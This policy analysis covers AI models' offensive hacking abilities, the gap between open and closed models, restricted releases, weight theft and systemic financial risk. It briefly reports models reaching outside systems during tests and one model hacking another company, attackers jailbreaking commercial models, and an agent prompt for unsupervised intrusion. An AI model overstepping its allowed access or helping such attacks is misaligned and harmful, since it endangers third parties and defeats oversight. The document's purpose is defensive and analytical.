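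A Lyptus Research study, which used 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts, found a similar gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study also found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind can complete tasks about half as long.

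If the best open model trails the best closed one by *L* months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, the closed model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month gap means tasks 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month gap means tasks 2.8 times as long.

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models on that index by an average of four months. An earlier edition put the gap at three months. For hacking alone, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Dario Amodei estimates that Chinese models as a whole trail American ones by six to twelve months.

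| Models compared | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro against closed models | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 against closed models | Attack on a simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| Open against closed models (Lyptus) | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Open against closed models (Epoch AI) | General ability | 4 months |
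| Chinese against American models (Amodei) | Overall lead | 6 to 12 months |

These figures differ partly because open models trail further at hacking than in general, and further in long attacks than in short tasks. Amodei compares countries, and some Chinese models are closed. His figure would also be higher if he counts American models still in private testing, which the other measures leave out. The figures don't show a clear trend. The gap AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

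### Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint test before then, the British and American testing institutes found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

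ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most serious goal is to run the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, far behind the best closed models, which averaged 20. No successes in 41 tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so Kimi K3 may still have some ability to produce such exploits.

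Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones". It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind by this measure. It also took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but the two institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it access.

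In practice, Kimi K3's users are less far behind than these scores suggest. UK AISI / CAISI turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal whom GPT-5.5 refuses may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar contrast for GLM-5.2, which was a few months behind in ability but much further behind on safety.

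### Whether open models have caught up with Mythos

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning people. Whether he is right depends on the ability.

Open models are already good enough to exploit flaws that defenders have just fixed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published in August, on security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built working exploits against recent versions of the browser. Keeping Mythos from the public does nothing to prevent this. Glasswing may make the problem more urgent by increasing the number of published fixes.

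Open models seem further from matching Mythos Preview in other respects. If Barry is counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model performs like the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. In that case, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index by November, seven months after Anthropic announced it. AISI warned in July that its own figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advance made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An average gap can therefore underestimate how long open models will take to catch up after closed models improve suddenly.

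Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and where the testers had not planted a way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. It could come later if more Chinese developers withhold their best weights, as Alibaba has done.

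### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on many of a stronger model's answers. Companies also use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival that distills a model without permission gets some of the benefit of the original developer's research without paying for it. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation.

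Distillation can copy only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. If safeguards block most requests for exploits, the copier gets many examples of good programming and few of good hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This limit would also help explain why open models are closer to the best closed models in general ability than in hacking. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is one of the Chinese developers that have reportedly weakened their models' offensive skills on purpose, which would produce the same pattern.

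Restricting a model also makes it harder to copy. About 200 known organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, so an outsider who wanted its answers would have had to go through one of them. With a public service, a copier can hide more easily among the many accounts. A restriction can therefore lengthen the gap it depends on, so a withheld model may not face competition as soon as a public one would.

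### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The players are an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer chooses *W*, the number of weeks that only the defender has the new model. During those weeks, the attacker uses the previous model. The developer can also release the new model to both at once or keep it from both.

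The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each step has a weekly chance of success, *κ*, that depends on the player's model, so it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average.

Landolt and colleagues estimate that someone using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw, 26% of writing an exploit, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it. Shipping the patch takes one more week. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to get a working exploit without copying a patch, and the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks on average, which gives the defender roughly an even chance of shipping first.

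In Landolt and colleagues' game between an attacker and a defender, a head start helps the defender more than a better model for both sides. When both sides got each new model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the rate of attacks rose and the defender ended up hardly better off.

The developer then weighs the defender's gain against the cost of waiting:

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*

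Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare with a head start of *W* weeks, *c* is the loss from each week of delay in public release, and *U*(*W*) is the developer's payoff. One unit is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that no user has patched. A head start is better than immediate release if *u*(*W*) − *u*(0) is greater than *cW*. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, while the delay caused a loss of 1.2 units.

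The estimate of how many weeks a head start should last is much less reliable than the case for having one. The best window was 24 weeks when the players competed over two flaws, but typically 12 when they competed over one. Landolt and colleagues could not measure the downside of waiting, so they chose a value for it. Five simulated security experts, all versions of GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances after reading benchmark results. A head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases when the researchers varied those estimates within the panel's range of disagreement.

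The result depends most on the assumption that the attacker cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere before the window ends. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to later work. If an equivalent open model appeared after four months, the last seven weeks of a 24-week window would still disadvantage the public but would not extend the defender's lead.

### Who is delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model of the possibility that Landolt and colleagues leave out. He compares four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. People who don't have access to a restricted model may get a substitute through theft, distillation, a reseller, a foreign release or their own research. The main variables are:

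- **λ_S and λ_D:** the yearly rates at which skilled attackers and ordinary defenders obtain a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years
- **q_S and q_D:** how useful the model is to each group
- **μ:** the yearly rate at which chosen defenders turn access into working protection
- **τ:** the length of their head start, in years
- **ρ:** the discount rate, which gives later years less weight

Commey calculates how much longer attackers have the capability than defenders while the developer restricts it:

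(1/ρ) × [λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)]

This is positive whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D). For illustration, he sets λ_S at 0.95, λ_D at 0.70 and ρ at 0.35. Attackers then wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17, and the formula gives attackers an advantage of roughly two months in discounted time.

If attackers can get a substitute by several routes, their overall rate of getting one is the sum of the rates for each route. If distillation made up a third of that total, blocking it would lengthen their average wait by half, from about 13 months to 19, but they would still get a substitute eventually.

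A faster route for attackers isn't enough to justify release. Unskilled attackers may have no other way to get the capability, so release helps them most. The overall comparison in Commey's simplest version is:

benefit of release over restriction = *B* + (αq_S/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ)

*B* is the benefit of release if skilled attackers could never get a substitute, and α is the harm they do with each unit of capability. *B* includes the gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from misuse by unskilled attackers, from being unable to recall the model, and from arming skilled attackers. The second term adds back part of the harm from arming skilled attackers, because they would have obtained a substitute anyway. Withholding helps as long as the total is negative. If misuse by unskilled attackers is serious enough, the total can be negative no matter how fast skilled attackers find substitutes.

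Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. He chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3%.

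The assumption that fits open-weight models least well is that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently, because a published model becomes available to both on the same day. After that, the difference between them is whether they can use it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which most small organisations don't have. The measured gap between open and closed models is therefore not the same as the time either group waits for a model it can use, as Commey acknowledges.

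### A nine-month restriction with a six-month gap

Suppose a developer gives a new model to chosen defenders and plans to release it to everyone after nine months. If open models trail by six months, someone else will publish an equally capable one three months before the planned release.

| Group | Months one to six | Months seven to nine |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders | Have the model | Have the model |
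| Attackers who can run the open model | Delayed | Not delayed |
| Attackers who can't run it themselves | Delayed | Delayed, unless someone sells them access |
| Other defenders who can run the open model | Delayed | Not delayed |
| Other defenders without the hardware or permission to run it | Delayed | Delayed |
| A state that already has an equal model | Not delayed | Not delayed |

For the first six months, the restriction works as its supporters intend. Attackers without their own model have to wait, and the chosen defenders can repair flaws before those attackers find them. Other defenders also have to wait, but they benefit from repairs to software they use.

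In months seven to nine, the restriction no longer delays skilled attackers. It still keeps the model from unskilled attackers, which may matter a great deal, but also from defenders who depend on a hosted service. A hospital may lack the hardware to run the open model, and a government office may not be allowed to use a Chinese one. These defenders now face attackers who have a capability they lack. The developer could admit them to its trusted-access programme in month seven without opening the model to everyone.

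The benefit of the first six months depends on how quickly the chosen defenders work. Commey's illustrative value for μ, the rate at which a defender turns access into protection, is 2.5 per year, which means an average of 4.8 months. If the open model arrives at exactly six months, a defender has a 1 − e^(−μ/2), or about 71%, chance of finishing in time, and a further 13% chance of finishing in months seven to nine. Protection is still useful then, but attackers could already have started using the open model.

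A defender who needs two years on average has only a 22% chance of finishing repairs within six months. Open-source projects may be closer to this slower case, since only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them had a known patch by November. Extending the restriction by three months does little for them, while money or staff to speed up repairs would help every month.

The answer changes if the attacker is a state that already has an equal model. The restriction then doesn't delay that state at all, even in month one. Early access still lets the chosen defenders repair flaws the state could use, but they are catching up with it instead of getting ahead. Excluded defenders are worse off for all nine months. Commey's condition for preferring open weights with safeguards in this case is:

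Δb + Δh_D − Δm > ρΔI

Δh_D is the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the model, Δb is the other yearly benefits of release, and Δm is the added yearly misuse by less capable attackers. ΔI is the one-time harm from publishing weights that nobody can recall. The state's own attacks don't appear because they are the same under either policy, so withholding can be right only because of what other attackers would do.

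It is hard to know which case applies, because a state with such a model would have little reason to announce it. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude. This suggests the group had no clearly better model at the time, though it may have found Claude convenient or wanted to keep its own tools from being discovered.

Commey recommends tying a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing the decision when a new foreign model appears or running costs fall sharply. In this example, the developer would have to reconsider at month six instead of waiting for the date it had announced.

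## Whether restricted models can be kept from leaking

A leak can end the defenders' head start before any rival catches up. A developer can cut off an outsider's access to a hosted model, but it can't recall stolen weights. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks, though no theft of its weights is publicly known.

### Mythos Preview on launch day

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group collects information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on the chat service Discord. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

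*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic. The group also had information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. With that help, the members guessed the model's web address, and they apparently needed no exploit.

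Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The claims about the launch-day start, the method and the group's activities all come from Bloomberg's report, which relied on unnamed sources. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access in April, but it can't show when the access began or everything the group did with it.

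The Discord group was reportedly using Mythos to build simple websites, and one member claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. If the members did nothing worse, the leak caused little harm. But Anthropic's engineers had obtained working exploits from Mythos overnight, so a criminal group could have done a lot of harm in two weeks.

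A developer can cut off an intruder only after noticing one. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that the company learned of the access from outside, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group reportedly still had access to the model when Bloomberg published. The group may have gone unnoticed partly because it made harmless requests, such as building a website, that don't look like attacks.

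The Next Web blames the leak on the gap between Anthropic's own controls and those of a vendor with access to its systems. It concludes that the leak weakened the argument for Project Glasswing but did not defeat it. That seems right, because giving a few hobbyists access is much less dangerous than a general release. But the restriction had also kept out defenders. Tech Brew cites an Axios report that CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not have Mythos Preview at the time, though the NSA did.

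David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence. The group had more than hacking skill to rely on, because one member worked at a contractor, though an intelligence service could recruit such a person. Lindner was also talking about access to the model, which doesn't necessarily include access to its weights.

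### Stolen accounts and hijacked servers

Criminals also use AI models that somebody else pays for. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models or trying stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service. One attacker sent the decoy complete instructions for an agent to find targets and break into them without asking for approval, for up to 100,000 steps.

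These numbers show that many attackers want free access, but not how often they get it. The numbers may also overstate how many attackers there are, because one attacker can send requests from many addresses.

The victim of such a theft pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and avoids being banned. Trusted access depends on knowing who the user is, but an identity check only establishes who opened the account. The attackers Symantec observed used a jailbreak to get past commercial models' refusals. A thief with a vetted security team's account would have less need for a jailbreak, because the model already refuses fewer of that account's requests. This makes such accounts especially worth stealing, though Symantec does not report finding any stolen ones for sale or in use.

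If someone steals access to a customer's account, a developer that has stored the account's traffic can look up what the intruder asked for and warn the owners of the affected software. Anthropic can't do this for the vetted customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

### Five levels of protection for weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights that sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should keep out. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, explained the levels in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

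| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals who attack at random |
| 2 | Criminals looking for any easy victim, for example with ransomware or mass phishing |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups with no state behind them |
| 4 | States with moderate resources, and leading states for which the company is a low priority |
| 5 | Leading states that are determined to get the weights |

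Ladish gives Lapsus$ as an example of a group that level 3 should stop. In 2022 its members, who were mostly very young, stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from the chip company Nvidia. They tricked people into giving them access and used no zero-days.

Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, because the most capable states would probably make them a priority. RAND suggested that the necessary research might take as long as five years. If so, a company that began when Ladish spoke would reach level 5 in early 2029. He also guessed that reaching level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a careful company at a disadvantage to its rivals. He therefore doubted that companies would reach it without government help, although he believed the problem needed no new science.

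His guess is now almost three years old, and he made it as an outsider. By the time he spoke, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time workers in 2022 to a few dozen people. But attackers have improved as well. A gang with a capable model may now be able to attack in ways that once took a well-funded team. RAND's levels depend on which attackers a company can keep out, so a company whose defences stay the same falls to a lower level as criminals get better tools.

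An AI company is also hard to defend because it has so many parts. Its staff use laptops, email and shared documents, its training systems depend on code that other people wrote, and its customers connect to its servers all day. Ladish compares this with the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose plans Chinese hackers stole by starting with the less secure of its many contractors. The Discord group also reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about state-sponsored hackers, insiders, employees under outside pressure and people who might apply for jobs under a false identity.

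Safeguards don't prevent misuse of a model once its weights have been stolen. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 are separate systems, so a thief could run the model without them. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, someone who stole the weights of the public version would have the restricted one too. Limiting Mythos 5 to a short list of partners therefore did little to protect its weights once Anthropic was running Fable 5 for the public.

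Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, which is only mildly reassuring. Ladish points out that most targets in leaked records of the NSA's operations never appeared in public reports of hacking, so most attacks by states probably go undetected. A theft of weights is also easy to miss, because the developer still has its copy. When an open-weight model is published, defenders know at once that attackers have it, but a state that stole a model could use it for months while defenders believed they were still ahead.

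### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay saying that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". The company may extend the delay if its security and safety work is not far enough along by January. Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

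The delay ensures that nobody can steal the new model before better protection is ready, but other measures have to protect the models Anthropic already has. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights and underlying technology harder to steal. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has begun to require these clusters for both training and running its most sensitive models. The requirement is new, so Anthropic probably trained its earlier models under weaker protection.

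Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps write. This leaves attackers fewer suppliers to go through, though new code has flaws too. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

The essay also describes restrictions that have little to do with theft. According to Johnson, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as an example for other companies to follow and for lawmakers to build on.

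Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify the delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when its security is good enough. The blog also notes that the company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

The documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to guard against the theft of weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). This was presumably the same delay. The filing makes the claim more believable, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors, as Tech Trenches concedes. It also presented the delay as a business risk, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training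 by More Than a Month* (2026) says could slow the company's progress and affect its revenue. Outsiders can't judge from either document how much safer the weights have become.

### What 18,000 fixed flaws show

Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei denies that the company had been unusually insecure and, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, calls the number "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". *AI thinks different* argues that other companies have found even more with Mythos, but gives no figures for any particular company.

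Published results from other searches are only a rough guide to how many of the 18,000 issues in Anthropic's own systems were serious. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them (20%) of high or critical severity. In Anthropic's scans of open-source software up to May, the model rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidate flaws (27%) as high or critical. At those rates, between about 3,600 and 4,900 of the 18,000 issues would have been serious. The true number could be much lower, since "security issues" may include minor faults in settings that Cloudflare would not have counted.

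The 18,000 issues show that Anthropic's earlier defences had many gaps, many of which probably existed while the company was holding models it considered too dangerous to release. An attacker would have needed only a few gaps that led to the weights, but the total doesn't show whether any did. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. That is some evidence against a theft, but a skilled state could have got in without leaving signs that Anthropic would recognise.

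A second, independent search of the same systems as they were before the repairs would give a better idea of how many flaws remain than the number fixed does. If that search found 1,000 flaws and 900 of them were among the 18,000 already fixed, the original total would have been about 20,000, leaving about 2,000 unfixed. If only 300 were, the total would have been about 60,000, leaving about 42,000. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it would probably underestimate the number of hardest-to-find flaws, which a state would be most likely to use.

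With these repairs, the head start nonetheless worked as its supporters intend. Anthropic had its strongest models before any attacker is known to have had them, owned the code that needed fixing and could pay people to fix it. Few of the open-source projects that receive its reports have those advantages.

### Whether every new partner makes a leak likelier

Lindner thought the April leak "was bound to happen". By his count, about 40 companies had Mythos Preview, so thousands of people probably did. He argued that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

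The arithmetic supports him. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking its access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 40% for the roughly 50 organisations at the launch of Project Glasswing and 87% for the 200 that had access in June. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a real rate.

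On the same assumption, the expected number of leaks rises from one every two years to two a year. The rate matters more than the chance of a first leak, because each leak gives the model to different people, and a later group may use it to hack rather than to build websites.

However, the April leak is weak evidence against adding partners. The person who reportedly helped the group worked for one of Anthropic's own contractors, and no report has blamed a Glasswing partner. A shorter list of partners would not have kept that contractor out. Contractors have contributed to other failures too. When four of Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests, the company blamed a testing partner for leaving internet access on, according to a filing reported by Hindustan Times. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta similarly cited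 a faulty setup during tests by the security firm Irregular when its Muse model hacked another company.

Outside evaluators create some of the same risk. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can check the company's safety claims, but they also give spies more people to approach.

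The objection applies much less to the weights. Glasswing partners never receive a copy of the model, so adding a hospital or a power company to the list does not create another copy to steal.

Whether a partner is worth the risk depends on how many people its repairs protect. For the same 1% risk, a supplier whose software runs on millions of machines can protect far more people than a company that only scans its own network. The latter could get much of the benefit from a service such as Claude Security, which takes no instructions and would give a thief less to use.

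How long a leak lasts can matter more than how many partners have access. If 50 partners each have a 1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, and each leak goes unnoticed for two weeks, outsiders would have the model for an average of seven days a year. With 200 partners and the same leak rate, the average would be at most two days if the developer closed each leak within a day.

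## How an AI-driven attack could become a financial crisis

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, thinks that even if developers try to keep hacking models from attackers, attackers will probably obtain comparable ones eventually through leaks, theft, their own research or open release. It gave this view in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, adopted in June 2026 and published in July.

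A bank that loses money to hackers can usually cover the loss, as it covers bad loans. Central banks worry more about an attack that stops many banks at once, or a service they all need. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that the main danger is that models let attackers find and exploit flaws faster and in many more places at the same time, rather than that they create a new kind of attack.

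### Shared software and shared providers

Banks use many of the same operating systems, open-source components, cloud services and payment networks. If they all run the same flawed program, each has to patch its own copy before an attacker reaches it. Attackers used to need time and skilled people to adapt an exploit to each bank, which limited how many they could attack at once. A capable model could do much of that work.

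Sharing a provider creates a different danger. If hundreds of banks rent computing from one cloud company, an attack on that company can cut off all of them, even those with excellent security of their own.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of an outage on a given day. If the outages are independent, three or more banks will have outages on the same day about once every 9,000 days. If the only cause of outages is a provider that all ten use, all of them will have outages together about once every 100 days. Each bank has outages equally often in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own record won't notice the difference.

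Supervisors can't easily see these dependencies. EU law makes most financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source code their products are built on. Relying on the same provider also has a benefit, since a provider that repairs its systems protects all its customers at once.

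### When one bank cannot pay

Banks pay out far more in a day than they hold in cash, because they pass on the money they receive. A bank that stops sending payments can therefore leave others unable to pay.

The numbers in this example are invented. Banks A, B, C and D each start the day with €20 million at the central bank. Each owes €100 million to the next: A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. On a normal day, A sends €20 million to B, B sends it on to C, C to D, and D back to A. After five rounds, the banks have settled all €400 million, and each has €20 million again.

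Now suppose an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not send them. B sends C the €20 million it has. C adds its own cash and sends D €40 million, and D sends A €60 million.

| Bank | Cash at start | Receives | Pays | Still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | €20m | €60m | €0 | €100m |
| B | €20m | €0 | €20m | €80m |
| C | €20m | €20m | €40m | €60m |
| D | €20m | €40m | €60m | €40m |

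Only €120 million of the €400 million gets through. Of the €280 million shortfall, €100 million is A's own payments. Three undamaged banks owe the other €180 million and cannot pay it because all the cash in the system is now stuck at A.

None of the banks has lost money, because B is short only the money A owes it. The central bank can solve most of the problem by lending B €80 million. B then pays C in full, C pays D, and D pays A. B repays the loan when A recovers.

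If a shared flaw stops both A and C from sending payments, B and D can pay only €20 million each, or €40 million in total. The central bank would have to lend B and D €80 million each to cover the rest of their payments. Even then, the €200 million that A and C owe would remain unpaid, because lending can't repair the computers they use to send payments.

Real banks usually have other assets to borrow against, and the other banks could stop paying A once they noticed the problem. A failure of the central bank's payment system would be harder to manage, because nobody could send or receive a loan through it.

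### Doubt about account records

The central bank can lend to B with confidence because it knows that A owes B the money. An attacker who altered A's records could put that debt in doubt. Restoring a damaged bank takes longer if its staff must first work out which records are right, and the backups may contain the same false entries.

Customers would have doubts too. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Customers who aren't sure its records are correct have a reason to move their money early, especially if they expect others to do so. They can't make transfers from a bank that is offline, so withdrawals may start at banks that still work but use the same supplier. Moving money to a safer bank can be sensible for one worried customer, even if it does great damage when thousands do it. The ESRB, however, describes such transfers as an irrational response.

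A bank that needs cash quickly may have to sell assets below their value, which turns a shortage of cash into a loss. In the May 2026 IMF blog post *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, Adrian and colleagues warn that extreme losses from a cyber incident could make it hard for firms to borrow and raise doubts about their solvency. They add that attackers could use AI to spread false stories about a bank while markets are already under stress.

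### Why banks patch slowly

Banks could close many of these routes by patching faster, but they have good reasons to be careful. Payment systems have to run almost without interruption, and a patch that fixes one program may break another that depends on it. Many banks also use old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. When a bank buys software, it has to wait for the supplier to issue a patch, and the supplier may have to wait for the volunteers who maintain open-source code.

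The ESRB acknowledges that regulators' rules on testing and managing changes keep systems stable but can slow defensive work.

Banks normally assess each flaw separately and repair the most dangerous ones first. This works when serious flaws are rare. If a model finds hundreds in a month, the assessments delay repairs, and the bank leaves minor flaws open for longer. Attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

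The ESRB also warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can turn a newly released patch into an exploit before a bank has finished testing the patch. The bank must then either stay exposed or install a patch it hasn't fully tested.

Installing patches faster can itself cause outages. Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage. It can expect one outage every five years. If the number of patches rises to 600 and lighter testing raises the risk to one in 200, the bank can expect three outages a year, even without an attack.

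Patching also has limits as a defence. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that most of the intrusions it detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes, as an intruder with a stolen password would. In 2025 these intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. Adrian and colleagues therefore want banks to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest.

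### What the international bodies conclude

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, calls the effect of frontier AI (the most advanced models) on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" (FSB, 2026). The statement appears in its press release on a letter that its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, sent to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in late August 2026.

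Bailey seems to have been ranking the dangers of AI, rather than all financial dangers, when he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern". In the press release, the phrase comes in a passage about frontier AI, after separate warnings about government debt, private lending and high asset prices. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reads it more broadly, as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

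According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Bailey wrote that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because firms depend on a few providers. He asked firms to prepare for several of them to fail at once, or for a technology they share to fail. He also asked governments to prioritize support for the safe release of models. The FSB has no direct power over AI developers and is considering what it can do within its mandate.

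The ESRB reached a stronger conclusion two months earlier. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It warns that AI is a source of systemic risk for which nobody has a fully effective remedy. It expects AI models to strengthen defences gradually over the next few years, but to help attackers more in the meantime.

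The ESRB illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios, to which it assigns no probabilities:

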